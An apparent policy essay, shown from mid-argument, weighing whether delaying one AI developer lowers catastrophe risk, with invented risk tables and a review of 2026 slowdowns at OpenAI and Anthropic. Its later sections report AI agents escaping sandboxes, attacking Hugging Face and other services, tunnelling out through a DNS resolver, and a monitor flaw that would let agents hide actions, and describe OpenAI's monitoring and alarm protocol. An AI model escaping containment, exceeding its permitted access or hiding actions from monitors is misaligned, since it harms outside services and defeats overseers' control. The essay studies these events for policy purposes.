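- A leader that someone delays past its follower leaves the follower's risk, *b* − *sG*.

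Delaying a leader that would have used up its lead therefore changes the risk by *b* − *a*, which lowers it only if the follower is more careful than the leader. Delaying a leader that would have rushed changes the risk by *b* − *a* − *sG*. In the invented case, this second kind of delay raises the risk by 17 points. It would lower the risk if B's risk were less than three points above A's, or if each month of safety work removed more than 6.7 points instead of one.

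These results depend on three doubtful assumptions: that the first system settles the outcome, that A uses up its lead, and that outsiders can tell which project is careful.

### If the first system doesn't settle the outcome

The first system could settle the outcome by causing a catastrophe, or by helping its developer or a government prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. In the chat MIRI published, Yudkowsky doubted the second possibility because he thought a system that powerful would be too hard to align in the time available.

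If nobody stops the second project, either system could cause a catastrophe. The next table gives the chance that at least one does. The two risks are independent in the first column of results and overlap completely in the second, where the safer system causes a catastrophe only if the other one would too.

| What happens | Independent risks | Overlapping risks |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes as soon as it can | 63% | 47% |
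| A uses up its lead | 61% | 47% |
| Someone delays A by 12 months | 57% | 47% |
| Someone delays B by 12 months, and A uses up its lead | 45% | 35% |

Delaying A is no longer harmful, because B was going to build its system in month 27 anyway and the delay gives A nine more months to make its own system safe. Delaying B is still much better, however the risks combine.

People who expect the leading project to stop all the others should be very reluctant to slow a careful leader. Those who expect the other projects to continue anyway have less reason to avoid slowing the leader, and a strong reason to look for ways to slow the others.

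### Would a careful leader really wait?

If A would finish in month 24 regardless of its lead, delaying B by a year would leave the risk at 30 percent. A's developers might rush because of commercial pressure or because they can't see how far along B is.

Suppose A could finish now but is considering waiting another month. If B doesn't finish during that month, the risk falls from 30 to 29 percent. If B does finish, the world gets B's system, with a risk of about 50 percent. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that B finishes that month is below about 5 percent. So if A knows only that B is between two and six months behind, it should wait two months and then finish, even though its true lead may be much longer.

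A delay to B is therefore more valuable if A knows about it. If a regulator publicly orders B to stop for a year, A can safely spend that year on alignment. If B has a secret setback of the same length, A will probably finish early anyway. Carlsmith similarly thinks safety standards should be adjustable, because the right standard for a project that obeys the rules depends partly on how fast the others are catching up.

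A can also lengthen its lead by publishing less research that helps its rivals. Grace points out that the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues did something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. A journal checked results and recorded who had found them first, but didn't publish the details until later. This removes some of the reward for publishing early. A developer that did the same should probably still publish safety research, since a careless rival may need it most.

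There is some evidence that a leading company will give up time for safety. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Amodei wanted to hold the company to a higher standard. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams advancing the frontier to projects that include alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Moving the staff matters as much as the delay, because if they had kept looking for better training methods while they waited, Anthropic would have made up much of the lost time in January.

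But a six-week pause is short, and at the invented rate of one point a month, it would lower the risk by about 1.4 points. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that an outside monitoring group had found earlier that month that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as in the previous year. A company that has doubled its speed can stop for six weeks and still be far ahead of its old schedule.

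Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei has also defended his company by pointing out that it held back its Mythos model for four months. Holding back a finished model protects the public from its misuse, but it doesn't necessarily use up the developer's lead, because the developer's own researchers can use the model and train a successor in the meantime. Outsiders can better judge whether a company is using up its lead by what its capability researchers are doing than by its release dates, which may reveal little about that work.

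### Can outsiders tell who is careful?

Suppose an outsider delays whichever of the two projects looks more careless. The risk falls from 27 to 15 percent if the outsider is right, but rises to 47 percent if the outsider is wrong. The outsider has to be right more than 62.5 percent of the time to reduce the average risk. Choosing by coin toss would raise it to 31 percent.

Delaying the wrong project matters less when the two projects are similar. If B's risk started at 35 percent instead of 50, delaying A by mistake would leave a risk of 32 percent, and even choosing between them by coin toss would lower the average risk to 23.5 percent. The choice matters most when one developer is much more careful than the other, which is also when the difference should be easiest to see.

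Independent assessments do find differences in safety between AI companies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded seven companies on safety. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. The others received Ds and Fs. But no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, the subject that matters most here.

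The ranking is more useful than the grades for someone choosing which project to slow, but it is limited by what assessors can check. They can check whether a company has published a safety plan and tested its models, but not easily whether it would follow the plan with a rival three months behind. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026, which says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". This is compatible with ranking Anthropic first, since the safest of seven companies can still be very dangerous.

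Actions that cost a company money are better evidence that it is careful than its promises are. A careless company can copy a careful one's policy documents almost for free, but it is less likely to turn away customers. Constantin reports that Anthropic refused to serve companies under Chinese state control. This is evidence of only one kind of care, since a company may take misuse by foreign governments very seriously and still underestimate the danger that its own system will escape control.

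Outsiders could judge developers much better if they had access inside the companies. Amodei wants the law to require the kind of inside access for evaluators that he proposed in September, along with testing by government agencies or organisations they license, as Ortutay reports. Evaluators who sat in on decisions would see what happened when a safety test threatened a launch. They would need similar access to several companies, because a detailed report on one doesn't show whether its rivals are worse. The most careless developers have the least reason to let evaluators in, so a refusal would be some evidence of carelessness.

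### Pressure works best on those who listen

Even someone who correctly identifies the careless developer may not be able to slow it. Grace attributes to Scott Alexander the objection that criticism from people concerned about safety mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful AI companies, while the reckless ones ignore it and build advanced AI first.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made a similar objection to Grace's essay. He imagined public pressure leading to limits on computing power for companies trying to build AGI. The limits might apply to companies that have AGI safety teams and openly say they are building AGI, but not to a company that dismisses AGI and says it is merely building powerful tools.

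In the invented case, suppose a campaign has a 30 percent chance of delaying A by a year and, independently, a 10 percent chance of delaying B by a year. If it delays both, A keeps its three-month lead and the risk is 15 percent, the same as if it delays only B. But the most likely success is a delay to A alone, so the campaign raises the average risk from 27 to about 31 percent. To break even, it would need a one in three chance of delaying B, slightly better than its chance of delaying A.

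Staff who leave a slowed company could add to the risk. Critics of a national pause expect the researchers who care least about safety to move to countries without one, and the same could happen between companies. If company A slows down, its most impatient researchers have the strongest reason to join company B. Their move would make A more careful, but it would also speed up B.

One response is to use methods that don't depend on whether the company's leaders worry about AI. For example, a chip supplier can refuse an order, and a regulator can refuse a permit. Shah's example also suggests a better rule, one that applies to any company training a model above a certain size or level of capability, even if the company calls the model a tool. In that example, a rule that delays A and B equally is as good as one that delays only B.

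Another reply is that people can choose whom to pressure. Grace complains that discussions of slowing AI often assume that "we" means the AI safety community or the United States. If AI safety researchers can influence only careful companies, the careless one's investors, its largest customers or the government of another country may be able to influence it. She wrote to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and roughly a hundred replied, with answers much like those researchers in the United States would give.

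This answers the objection only for people who have such influence or can find someone who does. A person whose only option is to criticise the developer most likely to listen should probably ask it to use up its lead rather than fall behind.

### Overhang

Shah's other main reason for opposing a slowdown was that an overhang of chips and methods would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over. Carlsmith worries that society would have had no chance to adapt to the progress that had built up.

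As a rough estimate of the overhang, a developer that stood still for a year could then get 3.7 times as much effective computing power for the same money. This assumes that the developer could use everyone else's new methods and that two trends continued. The computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months.

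If every developer stopped training while chips and ideas kept improving, the whole frontier could make this jump at once. If only one stops, its rivals keep advancing gradually, and any jump it makes when it resumes will mostly be to a level they have already reached. If a leader with a three-month lead stops, the frontier stands still for only three months before the next developer catches up. In that time, better chips and ideas would make each dollar go about 1.4 times as far, and even that estimate is too high if the leader had been responsible for much of the progress.

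So an overhang is a much stronger objection to a general pause than to slowing one project. An overhang could still matter if the slowed project is far ahead, but then the delay also gains more time.

Finding easy improvements to AI early speeds up progress. This counts against the argument, made by some alignment researchers, that heavy spending on AI now uses up the easy improvements and slows progress later, so that a slowdown loses most of what it gains. For example, a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon discovered that language models do better when they write out their reasoning. The technique took a few years to become widely known, and this overhang slowed AI progress in the meantime. When developers did start training models to reason in this way, the models' abilities improved considerably.

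Another objection is that alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on the best available models and correcting their own mistakes. If a careful company stops training, its researchers have to work with older models. They can pay to use a rival's newer one, but they usually can't inspect its internals. This is a good reason to wait until a careful developer has a capable model to study before slowing it, and perhaps to let it continue safety experiments during the delay.

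### Goodwill and public fear

Slowing a project can also antagonize AI researchers. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who thought an attempt to slow AI through regulation would fail and would lead AI researchers to see people who work on alignment as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites".

Grace accepted that AI researchers might punish people who call for caution, but she rejected the idea that such calls betray them, because she thought researchers had no moral right to endanger everyone else. In surveys at the time, the median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. She also thought that describing calls for caution as betrayal could make researchers feel betrayed, just as describing every evening with friends as cheating could make a partner feel hurt by something innocent.

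When campaigners try to slow one company, its employees may reasonably ask why the campaigners chose them and not a competitor, especially if the campaigners have friends at the competitor. Delaying company B so that company A can use a longer lead for alignment work looks exactly like helping A win. The campaigners can partly answer this concern by applying a published standard to every company and by asking A for something in return.

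Grace's essay helped make slowing AI a more common goal, but one reader who had found it very influential was unhappy with how people had pursued that goal. Many of the arguments that gained support were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation or damage to romantic relationships. The reader thought such arguments proved too much, because they would justify opposing a large share of technology, which has been the main source of human progress. Alliances with people who hold these concerns might still be worthwhile, but it is hard to work with allies without starting to confuse their beliefs with one's own.

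Broad alliances are especially hard to use for slowing one particular project. People angry about copyright will pursue whichever company used their work, and people who fear for their jobs will pursue whichever company sells the most useful product. Neither group has any reason to target the developer that is most careless about losing control of AI. They may well slow the leading developer instead, even if it is careful, because it is the most visible.

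Yudkowsky expected public fear to feed a race between governments. He also worried that if researchers then made a breakthrough in alignment, everyone might be too afraid to let a project use it. People might trust only a government project, which he expected to be harder to improve than DeepMind. A participant agreed that this was possible but thought it far from certain. Yudkowsky said he didn't want to dismiss the strategy altogether, but it seemed to lack any clear picture of how it would succeed.

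Many ways of slowing a single project don't require public fear. An investor can decline to invest, or a supplier can delay an order, without anyone outside the industry noticing. Governments have also become interested in AI since 2021 without much help from campaigners. Bessent already thinks of AI as a race with China. More public fear could intensify that race, but it has already started, so campaigners can't prevent it by staying quiet.

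### Who would be left with the power?

Delaying B by a year gives A a 15-month lead. If AI is as powerful as both companies expect, A could gain enormous economic and perhaps military power in that time. A's care about alignment doesn't guarantee that it would use that power well.

Carlsmith worries about concentrated power mainly in collective schemes, such as a single international project or one country enforcing restraint through military superiority. But he notes that racing to get a lead can also concentrate power, however the company later uses that lead.

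In the invented case, delaying B raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 73 to 85 percent. But A's longer lead could make the surviving world worse by giving A too much control over it. Delaying B is still better overall unless that world is more than 14 percent worse. The delay therefore makes sense if there is only a remote chance that a company with a 15-month lead would seize permanent power, but not if it probably would.

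A regulator can reduce the danger. Carlsmith points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, while several manufacturers compete. Similarly, an AI regulator could stop an unsafe project without controlling a powerful system itself. If it applied the same standard to A, it could also prevent A from using the extra time to build a system that competition from B would have stopped it from monopolising.

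This is harder if B is in another country. Carlsmith thinks advocates of slowing AI have been too reluctant to admit that doing so could help authoritarian states. Someone who thinks A's government is much better than B's has an extra reason not to slow A, even if the two projects are equally careful about alignment.

A longer wait also leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which a safe superintelligence might help prevent. Carlsmith puts existential risk from sources other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, an extra year adds a tenth of a percentage point of risk, compared with the 12-point benefit of delaying B in the invented case. The added risk would be higher if AI made biological weapons much easier to build during the delay.

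### Does Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduce risk?

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for A, and people who worry about AI disagree about whether the world is safer with it in the race. Amodei defends its role by describing a "race to the top", in which a company that succeeds commercially while taking precautions pushes its rivals to take them too. Ortutay reports that he believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A safety-minded company at the frontier also has money, expertise and influence that people outside the industry lack, and will have them when they matter most.

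Supporters of OpenAI once made a similar argument. OpenAI says in its charter that it is concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", yet it became one of the fastest competitors in that race. Critics of Anthropic think it has followed the same path by trying to be the first to build self-improving AI, even though it warns that such AI could escape human control.

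In the invented case, B would finish in month 27 with a risk of 47 percent if A did not exist. With A using up its lead, the risk is 27 percent, so A makes the world much safer. But this assumes that B would be just as fast without A. If competing with A or copying from it has sped B up by more than 20 months, the world would be safer without A. If B's risk started only five points above A's instead of 20, a speed-up of more than five months would be enough.

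Nobody knows how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have competed with each other anyway, so probably neither is 20 months ahead of where it would have been without Anthropic. Five months is more plausible, particularly for the developers that Anthropic accuses of training on Claude's outputs. The case for Anthropic's presence therefore seems to require it to be considerably more careful than its rivals.

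Anthropic's influence on regulation also matters, and its record there is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked draft of an AI bill that the company wrote. He found it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden so much state law, he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has made real sacrifices to take bold positions and has a relatively strong safety culture, though still an inadequate one. He thinks a company can be the best one available and still not be good enough. In his view, whether one approves of Anthropic depends largely on how hard alignment is. If careful people with good procedures can solve it, Anthropic might succeed after fixing some problems in its operations. If alignment is much harder than that, the outlook is grim whichever company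 leads.

When every developer is almost certain to fail, the difference in care between them matters less than a few extra months, so a pessimist should again want to slow the leader. Suppose the leader, A, has a risk of 90 percent and B has a risk of 92 percent. If A would otherwise rush, delaying it for a year lowers the risk to 89 percent.

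## What happened when a single AI developer was slowed?

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models. In the second half of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their own work. All these interruptions were short, and none covered all of a company's work.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | What the stop didn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Access to its two most advanced models | 19 days | Training new models |
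| OpenAI, from late July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, testing and products |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Probably more than six weeks | Smaller training runs, testing and products |
| OpenAI, September | Training its most capable models and running them with tools | 6 to 11 days | ChatGPT and other products |
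| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | Current products |
| Anthropic, future models | Using a new frontier model for capability research | 14 days per model | Safety research, and all research with older models |

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice, after separate incidents. The first was an attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026. Thousands of OpenAI's agents had hacked their way out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models, and hundreds of them took part in the attack (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The agents also broke into four services that OpenAI did not name (Fortune, 2026).

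OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Engineers then checked each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for caution: the company's next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach its "Critical" danger threshold. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

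Much of OpenAI's work continued as before. The company told readers of its newsletter that the slowdown was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, while the largest run was on hold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Five days later, according to Axios, it revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

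The company used the time mainly for security and monitoring. It separated risky work from the internet and from its other networks, and built a new system to monitor its agents. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. If the alarm concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

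The second incident happened on 20 September. An agent taking a test in information search was not supposed to have internet access, but it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up web addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing training again. Lotz (2026) mentioned this delay in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, alongside Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's essay of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*.

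千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) describes the second pause as broader than the first. The second pause covered training, testing and any tool use by the newest generation of models, though ChatGPT kept running. OpenAI also abandoned the training run that had produced the agent. That run had already penalised this kind of escape, so OpenAI planned a new one with more alignment measures.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its sandboxes, and they found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool.

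The September incident is also a rough test of what OpenAI achieved during the first pause. OpenAI's new barriers failed about a month after it announced them, but its monitoring worked much better. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached the human reviewers three minutes later. The monitoring may not always work so well, since METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in a trial review earlier in the year that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from it. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October.

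Outsiders disagreed about the first pause. According to the technology site tbreak, Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge dismissed it as "safety by press release" and questioned how much a company's promises are worth if no government checks them. Mowshowitz was very happy to see it but thought much would depend on the details and on whether OpenAI followed through.

### How much did the pauses slow OpenAI?

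If OpenAI had a one in three chance of being first, as in the earlier invented example, a complete two-week stop would postpone first arrival by a little under five days on average. If the largest run stayed on hold for just over six weeks, from 18 August until training resumed on 1 October, the same odds would postpone it by about two weeks.

Both figures are too high, because OpenAI never stopped completely. When a company can't do its largest run, its researchers can use their time, and perhaps some of the chips, for smaller experiments. Some of what they learn will make the eventual large run more efficient. The record number of experiments in August suggests that OpenAI's researchers were doing this, although some of those experiments may have been safety research.

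The new monitoring could slow the company more than the pauses did, because it continues to slow research for as long as the company keeps it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If all of its research needed this extra computing, and research speed grew with the square root of computing power, OpenAI would work about 9 percent more slowly, losing about a month every year. The actual loss is smaller because much of the company's computing doesn't need monitoring.

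Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had similar problems that summer. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models escaped from a sandbox because an outside partner had misconfigured the network. 千龙网 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, froze part of its reinforcement learning setup and paused nonessential training. So the two leading developers slowed down at about the same time, each because of its own accidents.

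By October, Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, so the pauses may have reduced OpenAI's lead. But companies had been overtaking one another every few months for two years, and the two could easily have ended up level without any pause.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, although there had been no accident. The company planned to use the extra weeks mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The delay doesn't affect the models that Anthropic already sells.

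*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His description is reasonable, since a rival trailing by the typical three and a half months could close about 40 percent of the gap in six weeks.

Anthropic may not have much of a lead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) described the company's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then using up its lead to do alignment research. CA23 expected that lead to be less than a month. If so, a six-week delay at the very end of the race would let a competitor finish first. A delay now is less risky, since Anthropic could still catch up before anyone builds a dangerous system. For the same reason, a delay now may not postpone the first dangerous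 system at all.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post argued about whether the delay was real. Archimedes suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next few weeks on the later stages of training anyway, in which case it would be giving up very little. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. RogerDearnaley pointed to the other sacrifices Anthropic had accepted, particularly the transfer of staff.

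The staff transfer is harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle. Rojas reports that the more than 100 people came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that advance AI capabilities. The transfer may also matter more than the delay. If Anthropic had a one in three chance of being first, a six-week delay would gain the world about two weeks on average, or about 23 person-years of work from a field of 600 alignment researchers. A hundred people who worked on alignment for a year would add 100 person-years if they were as productive as the existing researchers. They probably won't be at first, and some will work on other things, but even at a quarter of that productivity they would add slightly more than the delay.

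RogerDearnaley also explained why a worried company might slow down by weeks but not years. Suppose its leaders think there is an 80 percent chance that things go well if they build advanced AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. Dropping out would then lower the chance of a good outcome, and the company should avoid being reckless or moving more slowly than all the others. He guessed that Anthropic felt able to delay because OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn and Chinese companies were falling behind.

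In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) argued that the industry's calls for a slower pace may be sincere but would also be strategically useful to the leading companies. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, but Amodei announced other plans that day, so we can't tell what investors thought of the delay alone. Lifland, one of the critics who want much longer slowdowns, called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough.

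### Fourteen days before a model can help build the next one

Anthropic's other commitment is to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research that would make future models more capable. During the wait, it can still use the model to study alignment, and it can use older models for anything.

The wait therefore delays Anthropic by less than 14 days. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast as the old one does, waiting *d* days sets research back by *d* × (1 − 1/*k*) days. The speed-ups in the table are invented. The last two columns cover six generations of models, which is how many Häggström (2026) optimistically assumes there will be once AI starts to improve itself rapidly, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

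| Speed-up from the new model | Cost of one 14-day wait | Cost of six 14-day waits | Cost of six 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| 2 times | 7 days | 6 weeks | 9 months |
| 4 times | 10.5 days | 9 weeks | 13 months |

Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He compared Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. The 90-day wait, the longest initial wait Amodei wants the law to require, would make much more difference than 14 days.

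The commitment doesn't prevent Anthropic from selling a new model during the two weeks. If it sold one, competitors could use the model in their own capability research before Anthropic's researchers could, so the wait would slow Anthropic and might speed up its rivals. A law that applied to everyone would avoid this, as would a promise not to sell the model until the wait was over.

The main response from a rival so far has been an essay OpenAI published later the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and a limit on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Both companies had been asking for such common rules since September.

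### The June withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. An executive order that month had asked developers to give the government early access to new models voluntarily and had ruled out a licensing system. Yet Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the policy amounts to licensing in practice.

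The withdrawal shows that a government can act against a single named developer without a new law, a treaty or the company's consent. That matters for the case for slowing one project, because voluntary measures work best on companies that already worry about safety.

But the government only ordered the withdrawal of a finished model, which didn't prevent Anthropic from training the next one. The 19 days may have delayed Anthropic only through lost income and the distraction of dealing with officials. The order could even have freed some of the chips that normally serve customers.

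The withdrawal may have slowed other developers more. A company that trains its models on Claude's outputs would have lost its best source for 19 days, and a company that used the withdrawn models for research would have had to switch to weaker ones. But customers also had a reason to try Anthropic's competitors, and some may have stayed with them. The government's restriction on GPT-5.6 limited that effect, because OpenAI was not free to take every customer that Anthropic lost.

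### Did chip controls delay Chinese developers?

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules apply to the whole country but affect some companies more than others, and DeepSeek is the clearest case. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model it had intended to launch in May. Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on the Huawei chips, even with Huawei engineers in its office, and went back to Nvidia chips for training. Slow data preparation also contributed to the delay. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less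 world knowledge than the leading closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it.

This is good evidence that a shortage of suitable chips delayed DeepSeek by at least several months in 2025. But the United States was only partly responsible, since DeepSeek might have avoided the failed attempt if Chinese officials had not wanted it to use domestic chips.

Evidence from other companies is less clear. DeepSeek took nearly a year to match GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba were two to four months quicker under the same American chip controls. Meta, which faces no legal limit on buying Nvidia chips, took as long as Z.ai, so the controls can't be the only reason companies fall behind. Perhaps Z.ai and Moonshot would have been well ahead of Meta without the controls, but we can't tell from the dates.

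Restricting access to model outputs could be another way to slow a developer. RogerDearnaley thought Chinese companies had started to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made it harder to train on their models' outputs. Raschka's measurements don't support this, at least for the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was closer to the frontier when its weights became public than Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-R1 had been.

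Even if the controls delayed Chinese developers by months, they probably haven't postponed the first arrival of advanced AI, because none of these companies was leading. Their main value for alignment would be to lengthen the American companies' lead, which helps only if those companies use the extra time for safety. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of a company doing so. If the chip controls made Amodei more comfortable with that delay, they indirectly gained a little time for alignment.

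Export controls may also become less effective at slowing Chinese developers. Developers that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience to improve its chips. DeepSeek's failed run shows that those chips still needed much improvement in 2025. If they become good enough to train frontier models, American officials will have less control over how fast Chinese developers progress.

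### Asking researchers to stop

Another way to slow a project is to persuade its staff to leave. In 2022, some people worried about AGI proposed politely asking researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI to stop. Even those who stayed might push their employers towards safety work.

The proposal had obvious dangers. A researcher who feels accused of hastening a catastrophe may refuse to listen to anyone who raises the subject. Persuasion also works best on people who already care about alignment, so a successful campaign could leave the least careful researchers to build AGI. Supporters replied that a worried researcher who spends every day making AI more capable does little to restrain anyone. This seems right if the researcher keeps quiet, but less convincing if they might stop a dangerous training run.

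After publishing his proposal to buy time, Larsen talked with John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, about whom to approach. Wentworth thought most of the value lay in working out which people had to make which decisions. A company that sells software to hospitals, he said, should find out who decides on purchases at each hospital and call them instead of buying advertisements. Similarly, someone who wants an AI company to stop publishing its advances should find the few people who decide what it publishes.

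Larsen agreed that this was more efficient, but he still saw value in a better-informed workforce. He imagined an ordinary OpenAI employee who runs tests during training and notices that a model is rapidly becoming far more intelligent than people. The employee stops the run and takes the results to the company's leaders, who warn DeepMind. Both companies stop and use their combined lead of perhaps six months to work on alignment.

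Wentworth doubted that a large organisation would behave so sensibly. Once a company has more than about ten people, he argued, its staff increasingly do whatever earns them promotions. If a product has to pass a safety test before launch, they will find ways to pass it, even if they know in general that AI is dangerous. He thought a rule against publishing advances would be easier to enforce, because everyone can see when somebody breaks it. Both men thought OpenAI had about a hundred employees, few enough for someone to talk to all of them. Talking to every employee is no longer practical at the leading companies.

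Wentworth also warned that persuasion can backfire. Elon Musk was one of the first famous people to become convinced that AI could destroy humanity, and he responded by helping to found OpenAI.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic is the most prominent recent case of a researcher stopping work. Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X, timed to coincide with an interview in the Wall Street Journal. The posts reached tens of millions of views, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026). Coxon thought AI could plausibly be out of control by the end of 2027.

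Losing one researcher barely slows a company. If Anthropic had 1,000 equally productive researchers (an invented number), losing one for a year would set it back by about nine hours, and it could probably replace him within the year. Any larger effect had to come from what he said in public and from how his colleagues and managers reacted.

After Coxon resigned, Hubinger and Marks, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly supported parts of his criticism. Four days after the resignation, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next round of pretraining, the kind of work Coxon used to do, and moved more than 100 people away from capability research.

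There is little evidence that the first of these events caused the others. Amodei gave different reasons in September, namely the attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI was improving itself. Pachocki had published his own warning two days before Coxon resigned, and American legislators had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence the week before. Anthropic did not respond when SecureWorld asked about the resignation. Coxon may have made it easier for senior colleagues to speak openly, and their views may have mattered to Amodei. Coxon may also have been one of many people reacting to that summer's alarming events.

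The case offers some evidence about the worry that only careful people leave. Coxon's departure removed a worried researcher from the pretraining team, but it also prompted Hubinger and Marks to voice their own doubts publicly, and one resignation that leads remaining staff to speak up may achieve more than ten quiet ones.

### Measuring a delay of a few weeks

Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI or Anthropic would have progressed without these stops. The usual substitute is to compare a company's progress with its earlier trend or with that of rivals that didn't stop, but both comparisons are difficult here.

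The delays are too short to show up in public test scores. At the usual rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, while Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 alone spans 6.5 points. The frontier also rose almost twice as fast between June and November as it had before, so a company could have lost six weeks and still appeared to be speeding up.

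Rivals make a poor comparison group because the same events affected them. Anthropic had its own sandbox escapes during OpenAI's first pause, and the government restricted both companies in June. The companies also chose for themselves when to slow down. OpenAI stopped just after learning that its sandboxes were unsafe, so continuing might have led to another attack and a longer stop. Compared with that outcome, the pause may not have delayed OpenAI at all.

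The lack of any visible rush by rivals is weak evidence against substitution, because chips, staff and customers take time to move, and few would have moved over a two-week stop. If a regulator closed one company's research division for a year, many more of its researchers would look for other jobs.

The companies' internal records could settle some of these questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published their pretraining loss over time, and Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining. But a loss curve can't show how much OpenAI's summer pause slowed its progress, because the curve leaves out reinforcement learning. The dates and sizes of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs would be more useful.

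Anthropic's delay should be easier to study, because it affects pretraining directly. If the company's next model appears at least six weeks late and its loss is no better than Anthropic had planned for the original date, the delay will have slowed the company's progress. If the loss is as low as the old trend would predict for the later date, Anthropic's researchers will have used the wait to find improvements, and the delay will have slowed the company little or not at all. An outsider would need the original plan to tell which had happened, and the evaluators Amodei has promised to let into the company could ask for it.

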